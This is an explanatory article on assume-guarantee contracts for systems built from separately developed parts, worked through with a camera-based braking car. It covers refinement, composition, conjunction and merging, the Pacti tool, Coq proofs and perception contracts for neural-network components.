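# Assume-guarantee contracts for machine-learned components

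## What a contract between components is

Contract-based design is a method for building a system out of parts that different people develop separately. Each part has a written contract, which consists of an assumption about the part's surroundings and a guarantee about what the part does as long as the assumption holds. Engineers check each part against its own contract and then calculate, from the contracts alone, whether the assembled system meets its requirement. The method comes partly from car and aircraft makers and partly from computer science research on proving programs correct. When engineers write that a component "assumes" or "guarantees" something, they mean only that its contract lists it as an assumption or a guarantee.

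### Why the parts need contracts

Carmakers and aircraft makers designed most of their products in house until the 1980s, when they began to buy entire subsystems from suppliers. As Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone recount in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007), much of the value went to the suppliers along with the work, and manufacturers found errors late, when they put the subsystems together. Manufacturers later took back the design work closest to their competitive advantage and built the rest on standard platforms shared with competitors, such as AUTOSAR in the car industry. In both arrangements, one firm's engineers specify a component and another's build it, often before the neighbouring components have been built.

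Late integration is expensive. *Contracts for System Design*, a book by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), reproduces a 2008 survey by the market-research firm VDC. In the automotive industry, 63 percent of integration, test and verification tasks ran late, compared with about 30 percent of architecture design tasks. The figures are old, and integration was not the only cause of delay. In car projects, project management was a more frequent cause (54 percent) than integration (42 percent).

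Much of the trouble comes from things that nobody wrote down. Suppose a supplier has tested its braking controller only with accurate distance sensors, and the manufacturer connects it to a worse one. The car then fails to stop, although each firm has done its job. Benveniste and colleagues list the usual gaps in the specifications that pass between firms: failure modes and failure rates, interference through shared resources, and the limits of the conditions of use. A contract has a place for each of these, so omissions are easy to notice. *Contract Theories*, a 2015 talk by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, describes such documents as technical contracts that complement the legal ones between manufacturer and supplier.

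The larger benefit is that teams can work separately. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) call this independent design in *Pacti*, which presents a software tool for calculating with contracts. The system's designer finds a set of part contracts that together satisfy the system's requirement, and gives each contract to a different team. If every team delivers a part that fulfils its contract, the designer knows before assembly that the system will meet the requirement. The evidence that this helps in industry is less developed than the theory. Benveniste and colleagues cite an evaluation by the industrial partners in SPEEDS, a European research project that developed the method. The partners reported substantially better requirements, but they were assessing their own project.

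### From programs that finish to systems that keep running

The idea of pairing a condition of use with a promised result goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which introduced the notation P{Q}R. It means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and R later became known as the postcondition. Hoare credited the approach essentially to Robert Floyd, who had applied it to flowcharts. One of Hoare's examples is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. He proved that when it ends, the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y.

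Proofs of this kind can be combined. If P{Q1}R1 and R1{Q2}R both hold, and P is true at the start, then R is true after running Q1 and then Q2. R1 is both the result of Q1 and the condition Q2 needs, so nobody has to look inside either program again. The notation's one large limitation is that it guarantees nothing about a program that runs forever.

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, used the same pair of conditions to decide who is responsible for what. In *Applying “Design by Contract”* (1992), he explained the idea with the example of a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 m, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kg, the courier owes the client nothing. In software, the caller of a routine is the client, so a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and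 a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Meyer concluded that a routine should not test its own precondition again, since every redundant check is more code that can go wrong.

A braking controller never finishes in Hoare's sense, because it takes in readings and sends out commands for as long as the car is driving. The car's surroundings respond to those commands. Computer scientists call such systems reactive. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) extends Hoare's rule for joining programs to reactive systems, where each component is part of the other's environment. Its specifications are implications of the form E ⇒ M, meaning that if the environment behaves as E describes, the system behaves as M describes.

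Cimatti and Tonetta point out in *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design* that assumptions and guarantees describe the whole history of a component, whereas a precondition describes the moment before a program starts. Their example is a wheel-braking system that must act on the pedal signal within 10 time units. Its assumption is that two redundant pedal inputs always carry the same value and that the system never has more than one fault, neither of which a test at startup could confirm.

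Interest in contracts for physical systems grew in the 2000s, after Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger proposed interface theories, which combine assumption and guarantee in a single object. The SPEEDS project produced the version that keeps them as an explicit pair, first in the 2007 report and then in *Multiple Viewpoint Contract-Based Specification and Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2008). Westman and Nyberg (2018) describe SPEEDS as the point at which contracts grew from a technique for specifying software into a philosophy of systems engineering. The 2018 book, which Henzinger co-authored, treats both versions as cases of one general theory.

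### The definitions, and a car that brakes

A car follows another car and has to brake by itself when the gap becomes short. It does this with two components. The perception network, a neural network, estimates the gap from camera images. The controller, an ordinary program, reads the estimate and commands the brakes. The controller never receives the true gap, which is the real distance between the cars.

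| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | The weather is clear and the true gap is at most 100 m | The estimate is within 2 m of the true gap |
| Controller | The estimate is within 3 m of the true gap | The car brakes fully whenever the true gap is at most 40 m |

The controller follows one rule: brake fully when the estimate is at most 43 m.

A run is a complete history of the values of all system variables. Here a run records the weather, the true gap d, the estimate e and the brake command at every instant of one drive. Let B be the set of all conceivable runs, including physically impossible ones in which the gap jumps instantly from 10 m to 90 m.

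A component is the set of runs that it allows, M ⊆ B. The controller is the set of all runs in which the brakes are fully on whenever e ≤ 43. Its rule does not restrict the weather or the accuracy of the estimates, so the set includes drives in fog and drives in which the estimates are nonsense. Connecting two components leaves only the runs that both allow, M1 ∩ M2.

A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of runs, where A contains the runs in which the assumption holds and G contains the runs in which the guarantee holds. For the controller, A is the set of runs with |e − d| ≤ 3 throughout, and G is the set of runs in which the car brakes fully whenever d ≤ 40.

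An environment of a contract is a component E whose runs all satisfy the assumption A, written E ⊆ A. The controller's environment is everything else, including the network, the road and the car in front.

A component M implements a contract if it satisfies the guarantee G in every environment of the contract, M ∩ A ⊆ G. Incer and colleagues state the condition separately for each environment E, as M ∩ E ⊆ G. The two conditions are equivalent because A is itself the largest environment.

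The controller implements its contract. In any run that the controller allows and in which the estimate is always within 3 m of the true gap d, whenever d ≤ 40 the estimate is at most 40 + 3 = 43, so the rule applies and the brakes are fully on. The threshold cannot be lower than 43 m. If it were 42 m, the rule would not apply at a true gap of 40 m and an estimate of 43 m, and the car would keep rolling.

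With a 43 m threshold, the controller sometimes brakes early, because the true gap may be 46 m when the estimate is 43 m. The contract allows this, and even a controller that brakes constantly satisfies it. An engineer must add a second guarantee to ensure that the car moves.

Let ¬A be the set of runs outside A. The condition M ∩ A ⊆ G is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, so G ∪ ¬A is the contract's largest implementation. A contract is saturated if its guarantee counts as met in every run where the assumption fails, that is, if ¬A ⊆ G. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A saturates any contract without changing its environments or implementations. Benveniste and colleagues call the result the canonical form and use it throughout, because each contract then has a single representation and the formulas for combining contracts are simpler. For the perception network, the saturated guarantee is that the estimate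 was always within 2 m, or the weather was not always clear, or the gap exceeded 100 m at some point. As with Meyer's overweight package, "the system's obligations are void when the environment operates incorrectly" (*A Logical View of Composition*).

A saturated guarantee can be met even if the component errs while the assumption still holds. Suppose that in the third minute of a clear drive the network estimates a 60 m gap as 90 m, and that fog comes down in the fiftieth minute. The run as a whole violates the assumption, so the saturated guarantee counts as met despite the early error. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport found this flaw in their own earlier formulation and fixed it by requiring that the guarantee stay true at least one step longer than the assumption does. A simpler fix for the network is to apply the contract at each instant, so that whenever the weather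 is clear and the true gap is at most 100 m, the estimate must be within 2 m of the true gap.

A second loophole comes from treating components as bare sets of runs. A "network" that allowed only foggy runs would satisfy M ∩ A ⊆ G trivially, because M ∩ A would be empty. No real network can do this, because it cannot influence the weather. Benveniste and colleagues therefore extend the theory to record which variables each component controls. In the example, the network controls only the estimate.

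### A promise that nobody can prove

The proof for the controller used one fact about it, the 43 m rule, which anyone can read in its code. Hoare's 1969 paper opens with the claim that all the properties of a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. Hoare wrote that the normal practice at the time was instead to try a program on particular cases and, after enough successes, believe that it always works.

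Engineers rely mainly on testing to check the perception network's guarantee. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the estimate it returns for a given image. But the guarantee compares that estimate with the true gap, and only the image links the two. A proof would need an exact description of every image a camera could take of a car 60 m ahead in clear weather, whatever the car's colour or load and however low the sun, and nobody has such a description. So engineers collect images for which they have measured the true gap by other means, and count how often the estimate is close enough.

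Such a count gives a frequency, but under the definition of an implementation, a component either satisfies its contract or does not. Suppose the network's estimate is within 2 m on 9,990 of 10,000 clear-weather images with true gaps under 100 m. The condition M ∩ A ⊆ G permits no failures, so the network does not satisfy its contract. Even if all 10,000 estimates had been within 2 m, the test would not have shown that the next one would be.

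In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), Li, Nuzzo and colleagues saw a growing need for probabilistic contracts as autonomous vehicles came to rely on machine learning to interpret the outside world. They described contract theory for such requirements as "still in its infancy". Part of the obstacle is how contracts are defined. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) explains that safety can be judged one run at a time, but qualities such as reliability or mean response time can be judged only across many runs. A set of acceptable runs therefore cannot express a network's error rate over many drives. The controller's proof, however, still assumes a run in which every estimate is within 3 m of the true gap.

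## Refinement, composition and merging in the exact theory

The controller's proof needs estimates within 3 m of the true gap, and the network's contract guarantees 2 m, so the two clearly fit together. A whole car has too many contracts to check by inspection, so contract theory provides operations for calculating how they fit. Refinement determines whether one contract can stand in for another, and composition derives a system's contract from those of its parts. When several contracts apply to one part, conjunction or strong merging combines them. All these operations treat a guarantee as true of every run, so for now the network's 2 m error bound has the same status as the controller's 43 m rule.

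Unless stated otherwise, the formulas below are for saturated contracts, in which ¬A ⊆ G. The braking contracts apply at each instant, so we need only consider four values at a single moment: the weather, the true gap d, the estimate e and the brake command.

### Refinement

A contract C1 refines a contract C2, written C1 ≤ C2, if every environment of C2 is an environment of C1 and every implementation of C1 is an implementation of C2. For saturated contracts this comes down to two inclusions:

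A2 ⊆ A1 and G1 ⊆ G2.

Since A2 is the largest environment of C2, every environment of C2 is an environment of C1 if and only if A2 ⊆ A1. Likewise, since G1 is the largest implementation of C1, every implementation of C1 is an implementation of C2 if and only if G1 ⊆ G2.

Refinement weakens assumptions and strengthens guarantees, so the two set inclusions run in opposite directions. In Meyer's example, a courier's contract to deliver packages of up to 10 kg within three hours refines a contract to deliver packages of up to 5 kg within four hours.

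For unsaturated contracts, C1 refines C2 if A2 ⊆ A1 and G1 ∩ A2 ⊆ G2. The second condition requires C1's guarantee to imply C2's only where C2's assumption holds. Incer and colleagues use this form in Pacti because it contains no complements. Engineers usually write an assumption as a list of conditions that must all hold, and the complement of such a list is a long chain of alternatives.

Suppose a supplier offers a new network that works in all weather, up to 100 m, with an error of at most 1.5 m. The old contract assumed clear weather and a gap of at most 100 m. The new contract drops the weather condition, so every moment that satisfies the old assumption also satisfies the new one. In those moments, an error of at most 1.5 m also meets the old guarantee of at most 2 m. Both conditions hold, so the new contract refines the old one.

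A more accurate network can still fail to refine the old contract. One that is accurate to 0.5 m, but only up to 60 m, fails because its assumption excludes a clear day with a gap of 80 m, which the old assumption allows. A network accurate to 2.5 m under the old conditions also fails, because the old contract guarantees 2 m. The car would still brake in time with that network, since the controller tolerates 3 m, so the old contract was stricter than necessary. An operation called the quotient lets a designer calculate the loosest contract that would be sufficient.

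Checking whether one contract refines another requires comparing their assumptions as well as their implications (if A, then G). Cimatti and Tonetta explain that if only the implications were compared, a component could pass by narrowing its assumption, although other components control whether that assumption holds. For example, the unconditional promise "whenever the estimate is within 3 m and the gap is at most 40 m, the car brakes fully" has exactly the same implementations as the controller's contract, but the contract also obliges another component to supply accurate estimates. If a designer replaced the promise with the contract and compared only the implications, the comparison would miss this new demand on the sensor.

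### Composition

Composition takes the contracts of two connected components and returns the contract of the pair. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, define it through a principle that Abadi and Lamport first stated. Let M1 and M2 be any implementations of C1 and C2, and let E be any environment of the composed contract (A, G). The composed contract must satisfy three requirements:

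- M1 and M2 together implement it.
- M1 and E together are an environment of C2.
- M2 and E together are an environment of C1.

Many contracts satisfy all three conditions. The composition is the smallest of them in the refinement order, meaning it has the strongest guarantee and the weakest assumption.

The formula follows in a few lines. The largest implementations are G1 and G2 themselves, so G must contain G1 ∩ G2, and the smallest choice is G = G1 ∩ G2. The largest environment is A. If G1 and A together are to be an environment of C2, then A ∩ G1 ⊆ A2, which is the same as A ⊆ A2 ∪ ¬G1. By symmetry, A ⊆ A1 ∪ ¬G2. The largest set that meets both conditions is

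A = (A1 ∪ ¬G2) ∩ (A2 ∪ ¬G1).

Saturation means that ¬G1 ⊆ A1 and ¬G2 ⊆ A2, so multiplying out the brackets leaves

C1 ∥ C2 = ((A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2), G1 ∩ G2).

The composed contract's assumption includes ¬(G1 ∩ G2), the set of runs in which at least one component breaks its own contract. Correct components never produce these runs, so the surroundings need not rule them out. One component's guarantee can therefore discharge another's assumption.

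In the braking example, the composed assumption covers three kinds of moment:

- The weather is clear, the gap is at most 100 m and the estimate is within 3 m.
- The weather is clear, the gap is at most 100 m and the estimate is off by more than 2 m, so the network has broken its contract.
- The estimate is within 3 m and the gap is at most 40 m, but the car is not braking fully, so the controller has broken its contract.

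At any moment with clear weather and a true gap of at most 100 m, the estimate is either within 2 m, and therefore within 3 m, or off by more than 2 m. Both cases are on the list, so the assumption contains every such moment. The only other moments in it are controller failures, which a correct controller never produces. The designer can therefore drop them and state the system's assumption as "the weather is clear and the true gap is at most 100 m". The system no longer has to assume accurate estimates, because the network's guarantee discharges that part of the controller's assumption. The guarantee simplifies in the same way. Under the system's assumption, the estimate is within 2 m, so the controller's own assumption holds and the car brakes fully whenever the gap is at most 40 m.

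If the guarantee were 5 m, a clear moment with a gap of 50 m and an error of 4 m would be on none of the three lists. The composed assumption would exclude it, so the car's surroundings would have to prevent the network from making a 4 m error, which they cannot do.

The 100 m limit stays in the system's assumption even though the guarantee concerns only gaps of up to 40 m. Composition requires every component's assumption to hold, whether or not a violation would break the final guarantee. In this case it would not. Beyond 100 m the network may return any value, for example 10 m for a car 150 m away, but at worst the following car brakes unnecessarily, which its contract permits.

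A designer who already has a system contract (A, G) can check the parts against it without computing their composition. Cimatti and Tonetta proved that contracts C1, …, Cn, with saturated guarantees, are a correct decomposition of (A, G) if and only if two conditions hold. First, the parts' guarantees must together imply the saturated system guarantee. Second, for each part, the system's assumption and the guarantees of all the other parts must together imply that part's assumption. In the car example, the second condition holds for the network because its assumption is the system's assumption. It holds for the controller because the controller's assumption follows from clear weather, a gap of at most 100 m and the network's 2 m guarantee. Cimatti and Tonetta's tool generates such conditions from a system's architecture and checks each as an implication between formulas of temporal logic,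 a language for statements about how values change over time.

### Why teams can work apart

The theorem behind independent development is short. If C1′ ≤ C1 and C2′ ≤ C2, then

C1′ ∥ C2′ ≤ C1 ∥ C2.

The proof starts with the guarantees. Refinement gives G1′ ⊆ G1 and G2′ ⊆ G2, so G1′ ∩ G2′ ⊆ G1 ∩ G2, as refinement requires of the composed guarantees. Taking complements gives ¬(G1 ∩ G2) ⊆ ¬(G1′ ∩ G2′). Refinement also gives A1 ⊆ A1′ and A2 ⊆ A2′, so A1 ∩ A2 ⊆ A1′ ∩ A2′. Taking the union of the last two inclusions on each side shows that the composed assumption of C1 and C2 is contained in that of C1′ and C2′, which completes the proof.

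A carmaker therefore has to check only once that C1 ∥ C2 refines the requirement C for the whole car. The network's supplier may then write a stricter contract and pass it to a subcontractor, and the final system still refines C because refinement is transitive. Composition is also commutative and associative (Incer Romeo, 2022, *The Algebra of Contracts*), so more than two parts can be composed in any order.

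The all-weather network refines the old network's contract, so the carmaker can install it without rechecking the controller, and the old system contract still holds. The theorem guarantees only that old contract, so the designer has to compose again to benefit from the better network. The new system assumption is a gap of at most 100 m in any weather, because the controller's contract does not depend on the weather.

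### Several contracts on one component

Different teams often specify different aspects of the same part. Suppose a second team gives the perception network a timing contract: as long as the processor is below 80 °C, each estimate arrives within 50 ms. The two contracts, which engineers call viewpoints, now apply to one network, and composition is the wrong way to combine them. Benveniste and colleagues drew this line in 2007. Contracts on different sub-components combine by composition, and contracts on the same component, over the same variables, combine by the greatest lower bound in the refinement order, which is called conjunction:

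C1 ∧ C2 = (A1 ∪ A2, G1 ∩ G2).

The greatest lower bound of two contracts C1 and C2 is the least demanding contract that refines both. Incer (2024), in *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products*, derives its formula directly from the refinement order. A contract (A, G) refines both exactly when G ⊆ G1 ∩ G2 and A1 ∪ A2 ⊆ A.

Conjunction and composition have the same guarantee but different assumptions. Two connected components can rely on each other, so the composed assumption starts from A1 ∩ A2. Under conjunction, a single component has to work whenever either assumption holds, so its assumption is A1 ∪ A2. For example, the conjunction of the network's two viewpoints requires its estimates to be on time in fog if the processor is cool, and accurate on a clear day even if the processor is overheating.

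Incer Romeo, who also publishes as Incer, argues that this is often not what designers want. His example is a device that outputs data at a fixed rate if its input is fast enough, and uses less than a certain power if it is cool enough. Conjunction admits an environment with slow input, or a hot one, as long as the other condition holds. An engineer reading the two datasheets would take both conditions as requirements on the environment. Strong merging, often called just merging, captures that reading:

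C1 • C2 = (A1 ∩ A2, (G1 ∩ G2) ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ A2)).

For the network, the merged contract assumes clear weather, a gap of at most 100 m and a processor below 80 °C. When all three conditions hold, the estimates must be both accurate and on time; otherwise the contract requires nothing.

Passerone, Íncer Romeo and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2019), in *Contract model operators for composition and merging*, worked out exactly what merging leaves out. The conjunction of two contracts equals the conjunction of three others: the merged contract, which applies when both A1 and A2 hold; a contract that requires only G1 when only A1 holds; and a contract that requires only G2 when only A2 holds. Merging keeps the first and discards the other two.

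An implementation of the merged contract may violate each original contract taken separately. For example, a network that returns late estimates in fog satisfies the merged contract but violates the timing contract. Implementations of the merged contract are valid for both originals only in environments that meet both assumptions, although Incer and colleagues describe them as valid for both.

The choice between conjunction and merging depends on whether the assumptions are expected to hold together. Suppose the supplier gives the network an error bound of 2 m in clear weather and 6 m in fog, as two contracts. The weather is never both, so the merged assumption is empty and the merged contract is useless. Conjunction gives what the designer intends, a contract that covers both conditions with a bound of 2 m in clear weather and 6 m in fog. Conjunction suits operating modes, and guarantees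 that must hold even when another guarantee's assumption fails. Merging suits aspects that engineers expect to hold together, such as accuracy and timing in normal use. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, includes both operations. Its conjunction combines contracts on one component without loss, while its merging gives guarantees only where both contracts apply.

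The original theory also had a disjunction, the least upper bound of two contracts, and for several years nobody knew what it was for. Jean-Marc Jézéquel pointed out during a talk that it describes a family of products, each with its own contract.

| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2) | G1 ∩ G2 | Two connected components |
| Conjunction | A1 ∪ A2 | G1 ∩ G2 | One component; each guarantee holds under its own assumption |
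| Strong merging | A1 ∩ A2 | (G1 ∩ G2) ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ A2) | One component; both guarantees hold when both assumptions do |
| Disjunction | A1 ∩ A2 | G1 ∪ G2 | A family of products |

Viewpoints also save work at system level. Suppose the network and the controller each have an accuracy contract and a timing contract, combined by conjunction. Incer Romeo notes that the composition of the two full contracts refines the conjunction of the composed accuracy contracts and the composed timing contracts. A timing engineer can therefore compose only the timing contracts, and the result holds for the complete system. This result may be weaker than the full composition, because it leaves out environments in which one component relies on its accuracy assumption and the other on its timing assumption.

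### Keeping the results readable

The exact formulas produce contracts that few engineers would want to read. Incer Romeo shows this with two amplifiers in series. The first has input i and output o, assumes |i| < 2 and guarantees o = i. The second takes o as its input, assumes |o| < 1 and guarantees o′ = o. Anyone can see that the pair needs |i| < 1 and then delivers o′ = i. The formula gives this assumption instead:

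(|i| < 2 and |o| < 1) or (|i| < 2 and o ≠ i) or (|o| < 1 and o′ ≠ o).

It mentions the internal signal o, which the buyer of the finished system never sees, and two of its three parts describe broken amplifiers.

Pacti shortens such results by relaxing them. A relaxation of a contract is any contract that the original refines. Composition is the smallest contract that meets its requirements, so every system that satisfies it also satisfies any relaxation of it. Pacti may therefore return a looser contract, provided it mentions only the outer inputs and outputs. To support this, each Pacti contract lists its input and output variables. Assumptions may refer only to inputs, while guarantees may refer to both.

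For a connection in one direction, the algorithm for composition works as follows:

1. It finds the outer variables. Any output of one component that feeds the other becomes internal.
2. It takes the assumption of the receiving component and looks for a condition on the outer inputs that implies it, given the assumption and guarantee of the sending component. For the amplifiers, |i| < 1 together with o = i implies |o| < 1.
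3. It joins this condition to the sending component's own assumption and removes whatever has become redundant. Here |i| < 2 goes, because |i| < 1 implies it.
4. It relaxes the combined guarantees until no internal variable remains. From o = i and o′ = o it keeps o′ = i.

Replacing the long assumption with |i| < 1 is safe because the exact assumption contains every moment at which |i| < 1. If the first amplifier meets its guarantee at such a moment, the second amplifier's assumption holds, so the moment belongs to the first part of the formula. If the first amplifier breaks its guarantee, the moment belongs to the second part. This argument uses one component's guarantee to establish the other's assumption. Doing this in both directions at once can be circular, and Pacti returns an error when each component's assumptions constrain a signal that the other produces.

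The first kind of condition that Pacti supports is the linear inequality. A program can test whether one list of inequalities implies another by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. In the car example, −2 ≤ e − d ≤ 2 implies −3 ≤ e − d ≤ 3, because the largest value of e − d that the network's guarantee permits is 2, which is below 3, and the smallest is −2, which is above −3. The controller's guarantee, "brakes fully whenever the gap is at most 40 m", is a conditional and not a linear inequality, but a designer can move d ≤ 40 into the assumption and write full braking as a command of at least 1.

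*Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) gives an example with less obvious arithmetic. One subsystem assumes |i| ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i ≤ 2o + 2. The next assumes −1 ≤ o ≤ 0.2 and guarantees o′ ≤ o. For their composition, Pacti returns the assumption 0 ≤ i ≤ 0.2 and the guarantee o′ ≤ i. The upper limit on i keeps o at or below 0.2, and the lower limit makes 2o + 2 at least 0, so o is at least −1. With the first guarantee weakened to |o| ≤ 3, Pacti reported that it no longer satisfied the next subsystem's assumption. The same mismatch occurs when a network guarantees 5 m and the controller after it assumes 3 m.

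If the relaxed contract refines the system requirement, so does the exact one. The exact contract may also refine the requirement when the relaxed one does not, because relaxation can discard detail that refinement depends on. Pacti's composition is also not associative in general, unlike the exact operation. For example, suppose a dashboard display and the controller both read the network's estimate. Composing the network with the controller first removes the estimate from the list of outputs, so the display can no longer be connected to it.

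The largest calculations in the aerospace work concern a small spacecraft approaching an asteroid. Rouquette and colleagues wrote a contract for each task, such as charging the battery or sending data to Earth, with separate viewpoints for power, science data and navigation. They composed the tasks in sequence and merged the viewpoints. From the power contracts, Pacti derived that the battery must start with at least the charge the first task could use in the worst case, an assumption nobody had written down for the sequence.

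Generating the scenarios for five-step sequences took 16.3 seconds and required 2,016 compositions and 1,680 merges. Testing 20,000 combinations of spacecraft capabilities and mission requirements then took a little over three minutes, and 401 were feasible. For 20-step sequences, generation took 97.8 seconds, with up to 187 constraints in a single composition, and 244 of 20,000 combinations were feasible. These speeds depend on the linear form of the contracts, which suits batteries and data stores better than images. Others have since built on Pacti, and *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses its composition operation to find faults.

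### A machine-checked version

The proofs above are short enough to check by hand, but safety engineers may want machine-checked proofs. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, formalised the theory in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They proved that the two inclusions for refinement agree with the definition through environments and implementations, and that the conjunction formula gives the greatest lower bound. They also proved that the composition formula meets the three requirements and refines every other contract that meets them.

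In the Coq formalization by Kastenbaum and colleagues, components are sets of states, where a state assigns one value to each variable. Contracts over different variables were harder to formalize, because an engineer has to extend two such contracts to a common set of variables before composing them. Paper proofs can leave this step implicit, but Coq requires a definition for it, and Kastenbaum and colleagues verified it only in part.

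They also point out that composition can return an unusable contract. If a designer connects the clear-weather network to a fog-lamp controller whose contract assumes fog, no moment satisfies both assumptions, so the composed assumption contains only moments in which one of the components breaks its contract. The formula gives no warning, and the designer has to notice that no working system has such an environment.

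## What a contract for a perception network can say

In the braking example, the network's contract guarantees an estimate within 2 m of the true gap, but the network's input is an image. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, and no known formula over them exactly describes the images in which the car ahead is 38 m away. Engineers therefore have to decide which variables a perception network's contract should mention before they can write it.

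### Contracts over images

An early approach stated the network's contract in terms of the network's own inputs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) considers a car that must stop within 3 seconds whenever a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle guarantees that the car stops within 3 seconds whenever the network outputs "red". The contract for the network consists of many statements, each guaranteeing that every input within a distance r of a central input c receives the same label as c.

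A clustering algorithm finds candidates for these statements by grouping training inputs that lie close together and share a label. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives that label everywhere in the ball around each group. Păsăreanu and colleagues reported results for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones in which small neural networks recommend turns. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advice, they proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them the network never gives wrong advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular piece of wrong advice.

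The ACAS Xu networks have five numerical inputs, such as the distance and angle of the other aircraft, so a ball of inputs is a set of similar encounters. A ball around a photograph is a set of photographs with slightly altered pixels, and a picture of the same traffic light taken from two metres further back will normally lie outside it. The network's contract requires nothing for images outside the ball, so the two contracts together no longer imply that the car stops. Păsăreanu and colleagues call their evidence conditional for this reason, and they propose run-time guards that detect inputs outside the proven regions and trigger a fail-safe action. Such a guard would probably trigger most of the time on camera images. Even inside a ball, the solver proves only that the label stays the same, and the claim that every image in the ball shows a red light remains a hypothesis.

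### Contracts over the true state

The usual solution is to state the guarantee in terms of the true state and leave out the image. The 2 m guarantee has this form because it relates the estimate e to the true gap d, which the network never receives. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) compares the true state to a ghost variable, which program verifiers add to a specification but the running program does not use. The component under contract is then the camera and the network together, which takes in the world and outputs an estimate. Anything besides the true state that affects the image, such as weather and lighting, belongs to the operating conditions in the assumption.

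Astorga and colleagues introduced the term perception contract for a specification of this kind. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. Let o(x, w) be the estimate that the real camera and network return in state x under operating conditions w. The map is a perception contract for a given range of states and conditions if it satisfies two requirements:

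- **Conformance:** o(x, w) lies in M(x) for every state x and every condition w in the range.
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe if its perception may return any estimate in M(x) in place of the real one.

If both hold, the real system is safe, because each of its runs is also a possible run of the system with M in place of the network. The range must include every state the real system reaches. This looks circular, because the network's estimates help determine those states.

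For the braking car, let M(d) be the set of estimates from d − 2 to d + 2, for gaps d up to 100 m in clear weather. Correctness follows because the controller's contract has been proved for errors of up to 3 m. Conformance requires the network's estimate to be within 2 m of the gap for every car, road and position of the sun possible in clear weather.

M must be loose enough for a real network to conform and strict enough for the proof to succeed. If M allowed every estimate, any network would conform, but the proof would fail because the controller could receive 60 m at a true gap of 30 m. If M allowed only the exact gap, the proof would be trivial, but no real network would conform. The size of an error also does not determine whether it is acceptable. At a true gap of 30 m, an estimate of 10 m is wrong by 20 m, but the car still brakes. At a true gap of 40 m, an estimate of 44 m is wrong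 by only 4 m, but the brakes stay off.

A perception contract can be written as a pair (A, G). The assumption A is that the state and the operating conditions lie in the stated range, and the guarantee G is that the estimate lies in M(x). Conformance means the camera and network implement (A, G). Correctness means (A, G), composed with the contracts of the controller and the vehicle, refines the system's contract. Engineers can prove correctness because it depends only on formulas they have written down: the map, the controller's rule and a model of the vehicle's motion. They can only test conformance, since it depends on how the network's estimates compare with the world.

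### Lanes, crop rows, runways and gates

Astorga and colleagues first tried the idea on a simulated electric car. The car follows its lane using LaneNet, a 2018 network that finds lane markings, and a standard steering controller. Its state is its distance from the centre of the lane and its heading relative to the lane. They began with perfect perception and an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every step. Here the invariant is that the car's deviation, √(distance² + heading²), never grows. An estimate is acceptable in a given state if the resulting steering command preserves the invariant.

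This invariant was too strict for any real network. When the car is a few centimetres to the right of the centre, a tiny error can make the network estimate that it is on the left, and the controller then steers it further right. Astorga and colleagues therefore let small deviations grow up to a threshold of 1.0, which still keeps the car in a 4 m wide lane.

They generated the contracts automatically because they doubted that people could predict a trained network's errors in each situation. They divided the states into 40 regions and ran a loop in each. A learning program proposed a formula that allowed every harmless pair of true state and estimate in the data. A constraint solver then searched for a pair that the formula allowed but that broke the invariant. If the solver found one, the learning program used it as a counterexample and proposed a new formula.

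The data came from 24,144 simulated images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. In 30 of the 40 regions, every image led to a harmless estimate. With formulas that could refer to both true and estimated values, the loop found a contract in 33 regions when the car drove at a constant 2.8 m/s, and in all 40 when the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that some of these contracts lack a complete proof of correctness, because they accepted a formula when the solver returned only spurious counterexamples.

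One of the learned contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre and already heading back towards it. Let s be the error in the estimated position, in metres, plus the error in the estimated heading, in radians, counted as positive when the estimate places the car too far right. If s is below 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132. If s is between 0.163 and 0.415, the true state and the estimated heading must satisfy a further inequality. Values of s above 0.415 are forbidden. Unlike a single error bound such as "within 2 m", the formula sets no lower limit on s, because an estimate that places the car too far left only makes it steer back harder.

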